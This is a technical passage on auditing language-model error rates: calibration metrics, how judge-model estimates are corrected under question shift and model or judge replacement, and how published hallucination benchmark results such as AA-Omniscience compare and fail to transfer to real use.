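The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how many answers are checked and how they are grouped. Suppose a score is perfectly calibrated and all its values are close to 0.15. If the operator sorts 400 checked answers into ten groups of 40, the share of errors in each group will differ from 15% by chance, and the measured ECE will be about 0.044 on average. It will be about 0.062 with twenty groups of 20, and about 0.014 with 4,000 answers in ten groups. An ECE of 0.04 from a small test set may therefore come from a perfectly calibrated score. To check, the operator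 can simulate right and wrong answers from the scores and calculate the ECE that a perfectly calibrated score would produce on a sample of the same size.

Zhao and colleagues report R², which measures how closely the error rates in different groups follow a straight line as the score rises. R² can be perfect even if the score is always half the true risk. For example, if three groups of equal size have scores of 5%, 10% and 15% and error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the points lie exactly on a line and R² is 1, but the mean score is 10% and the true error rate is 20%.

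AUROC does not measure calibration, and it is noisy in a small audit. With 60 wrong and 340 right answers, an AUROC of 0.70 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.08, which is too wide to distinguish it from 0.75.

A detector's AUROC can come largely from response length. Suppose that half of the 800 answers are short and 10% of these are wrong, while 20% of the long ones are wrong, perhaps because they contain more claims. A detector that uses only length then has an AUROC of 0.60, which is higher than the 0.57 of the risk function in the earlier example. Some signals, such as the probability of the whole string, depend on length by construction. An evaluator can check whether a detector adds anything beyond length by comparing its AUROC with that of length alone, or by computing the AUROC separately for answers of similar length.

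Comparing two models fairly requires error rates at the same coverage (the share of questions answered), or the full curve of error against coverage. Suppose model A answers 60% of questions with an error rate of 8%, and model B answers 90% with an error rate of 15%. If B's most confident answers, covering 60% of the questions, are wrong 5% of the time, and its other answers are wrong 35% of the time, then B has the lower error rate at A's coverage.

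No confidence score carries over reliably from one set of questions to another. Bouchard and Chauhan tested many scores on several question-answering benchmarks and found that their ranking changed considerably between datasets, although scores based on repeated samples or token probabilities consistently did better than those from judge models. They recommend using graded responses from each application to choose its score.

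### New questions

An audit's error rate applies to the questions people were asking at the time. If the mix of subjects changes, the error rate changes too, even if the model stays the same. An operator who can sort questions by subject can easily correct for part of this change. In the earlier example, with error rates of 5% in geography and 55% in law, the overall rate rises from 10% to 15% if the share of law questions goes from a tenth to a fifth. The operator can calculate this without checking more answers, provided the error rate within each subject has not changed.

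A judge model can detect some of the remaining change, but how well depends on the correction. Suppose an audit finds a 15% error rate with the judge above, and harder questions then raise the true rate to 30%. If the judge still flags 80% of errors and 5% of right answers, it now flags 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 27.5% of all answers. The Rogan–Gladen correction then gives exactly 30%. Prediction-powered inference gives 26.3%, because it subtracts the average gap between the judge and the truth in the old checks, and that gap changes with the error rate.

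Lee and colleagues simulated calibration sets in which between 25% and 75% of the answers were right, while the share in the test set stayed at 50%. Only the Rogan–Gladen correction remained unbiased. *Causal Judge Evaluation* proposes fitting a curve from a judge's continuous scores to verified labels. In the paper's tests, this method needed fewer labels than the Rogan–Gladen correction for the same precision. But it was off by 14 percentage points in one direction when 30% of the calibration answers were right, and by 14 in the other when 70% were. The Rogan–Gladen correction was off by less than 0.7 points on average.

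The correction depends on the judge being as accurate on the new questions as it was on the old ones. Questions that are harder for the model are often harder for the judge too. If the judge catches only 60% of the errors on them, it flags 21.5% of answers, and correcting with the old catch rate gives an estimated error rate of 22% when the true rate is 30%. Only new checks can reveal this, so an operator should verify a few answers every week or month rather than many all at once.

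### New model versions

When a new version replaces the model, the old verdicts no longer apply because the answers are different. People can still grade the new answers against the reference answers. The judge's measured catch rate may not carry over to the new version, even though the judge has not changed.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows why this is risky. Fiedler compared how Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered MMLU-Pro questions, with Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as judges. The table gives Youden's J for each combination of model and judge.

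| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

On biology, both judges were much worse at telling Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. A shared developer can't fully explain this, since Mistral Large had the same difficulty. For Mistral Large, the 95% interval for J on Gemma 3's biology answers includes zero, so its verdicts on them may have carried no information. In the subject with the more severe failures, comparing the two models using a single calibration gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

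The numbers used above can produce the same reversal. Suppose the old version has a 15% error rate and the judge catches 80% of its errors. The new version has an 18% error rate, but its mistakes are more plausible, so the judge catches only 60% of them. The judge flags 14.9% of the new answers. Correcting this with the old catch rate gives an estimated error rate of 13.2%, so the model appears to have improved when it has become worse.

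Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting it with the difference in J between models. The interval for that difference must include zero before a calibration is reused, but this does not prove that reuse is safe. In his simulations, PPI++ was much more stable when it used checks on the model being evaluated, though every method should be used with caution when J is low.

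Replacing the judge causes a similar problem. Nguyen and Ghose (2026), in *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, had Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 rate the quality of summaries, then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Ratings from two different judges differed by 0.16 on average, while repeated ratings from the same judge differed by 0.03. When the researchers split each rating into a checklist of yes/no questions and trained a small model on human ratings to combine the answers, the average difference between judges fell to 0.04. They used only one dataset, and judges that agree can still all be wrong, so a new judge also needs new checks.

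### Current results on wrong answers and abstentions

An audit may still be needed when a developer or benchmark has published an error rate. AA-Omniscience is the most useful source of published rates because it counts correct, partly correct, wrong and missing answers separately. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The table combines results that Jackson and colleagues published at the benchmark's launch with later ones from Artificial Analysis. The error rates are calculated from the published scores, most of which are rounded. The last column gives a range because the published results don't separate partly correct answers from abstentions.

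| Model | Question set and date | Correct | Net score | Wrong, per question | Wrong, per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original, November 2025 | 36% | 4.8 | 31% | 31–46% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Original, April 2026 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 37–39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Original, September 2026 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 24–26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | v1.1, late 2026 | 68% | 46 | 22% | 22–24% |
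| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | v1.1, late 2026 | about 59% | 54 | about 5% | 5–7% |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the current version, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score. Carbon's accuracy is about nine percentage points lower than Fable's, but its error rate is about 17 points lower. In Artificial Analysis's April results, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of all models, but its net score was 13 points below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. GPT-6 Astra narrowly led Artificial Analysis's September results on the original questions, with a net score of 44.

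A model can get a low hallucination rate, as this benchmark defines it, by answering very few questions. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the current version, 4%, but its net score is below the top three, so it must get fewer than half of the questions right. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would have had a net score of zero and ranked fourth of the 36 models at the launch.

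Other factual tests give different rates. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports results on an internal set of difficult, human-written questions. The model got 60.1% right and was unsure on 12.9%. The remaining 27% were wrong, which is 31% of the questions it answered.

### Why benchmark rates do not carry over

Benchmark rates transfer to other questions from the same source. AA-Omniscience has a public and a private set, and across 86 models the net scores on the two sets correlate at 0.991 and differ by 0.2 points on average. But the questions people ask in real use come from a different population.

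One reason is that the benchmark contains only hard questions. Jackson and colleagues tested each candidate question on models from many laboratories and kept a set that was difficult enough. For the current version, Artificial Analysis also removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores even though the models hadn't changed. Suppose 90% of a firm's questions are easy, with an error rate of 2%, and 10% are hard, with an error rate of 40%. The firm's overall error rate is 5.8%, but a benchmark of only the hard questions would give an estimate of 40%. Jackson and colleagues also warn that their classification of models as more or less reliable may not hold for questions of different difficulty.

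The benchmark can also make a model look safer than it is in use. Its prompt tells the model to answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, which users rarely do. Its questions call for a short, exact answer, while a user may get several paragraphs with a dozen claims. On the other hand, models take the test without search or other tools, which many assistants have.

Even the ranking of models can change from one subject to another. At the launch, models from three different laboratories led in the six subject areas, so the best overall model was not the best choice for every firm. A benchmark can help an operator decide which models to try, but the operator still has to check the chosen model's answers to the operator's own questions to estimate its error rate on them.
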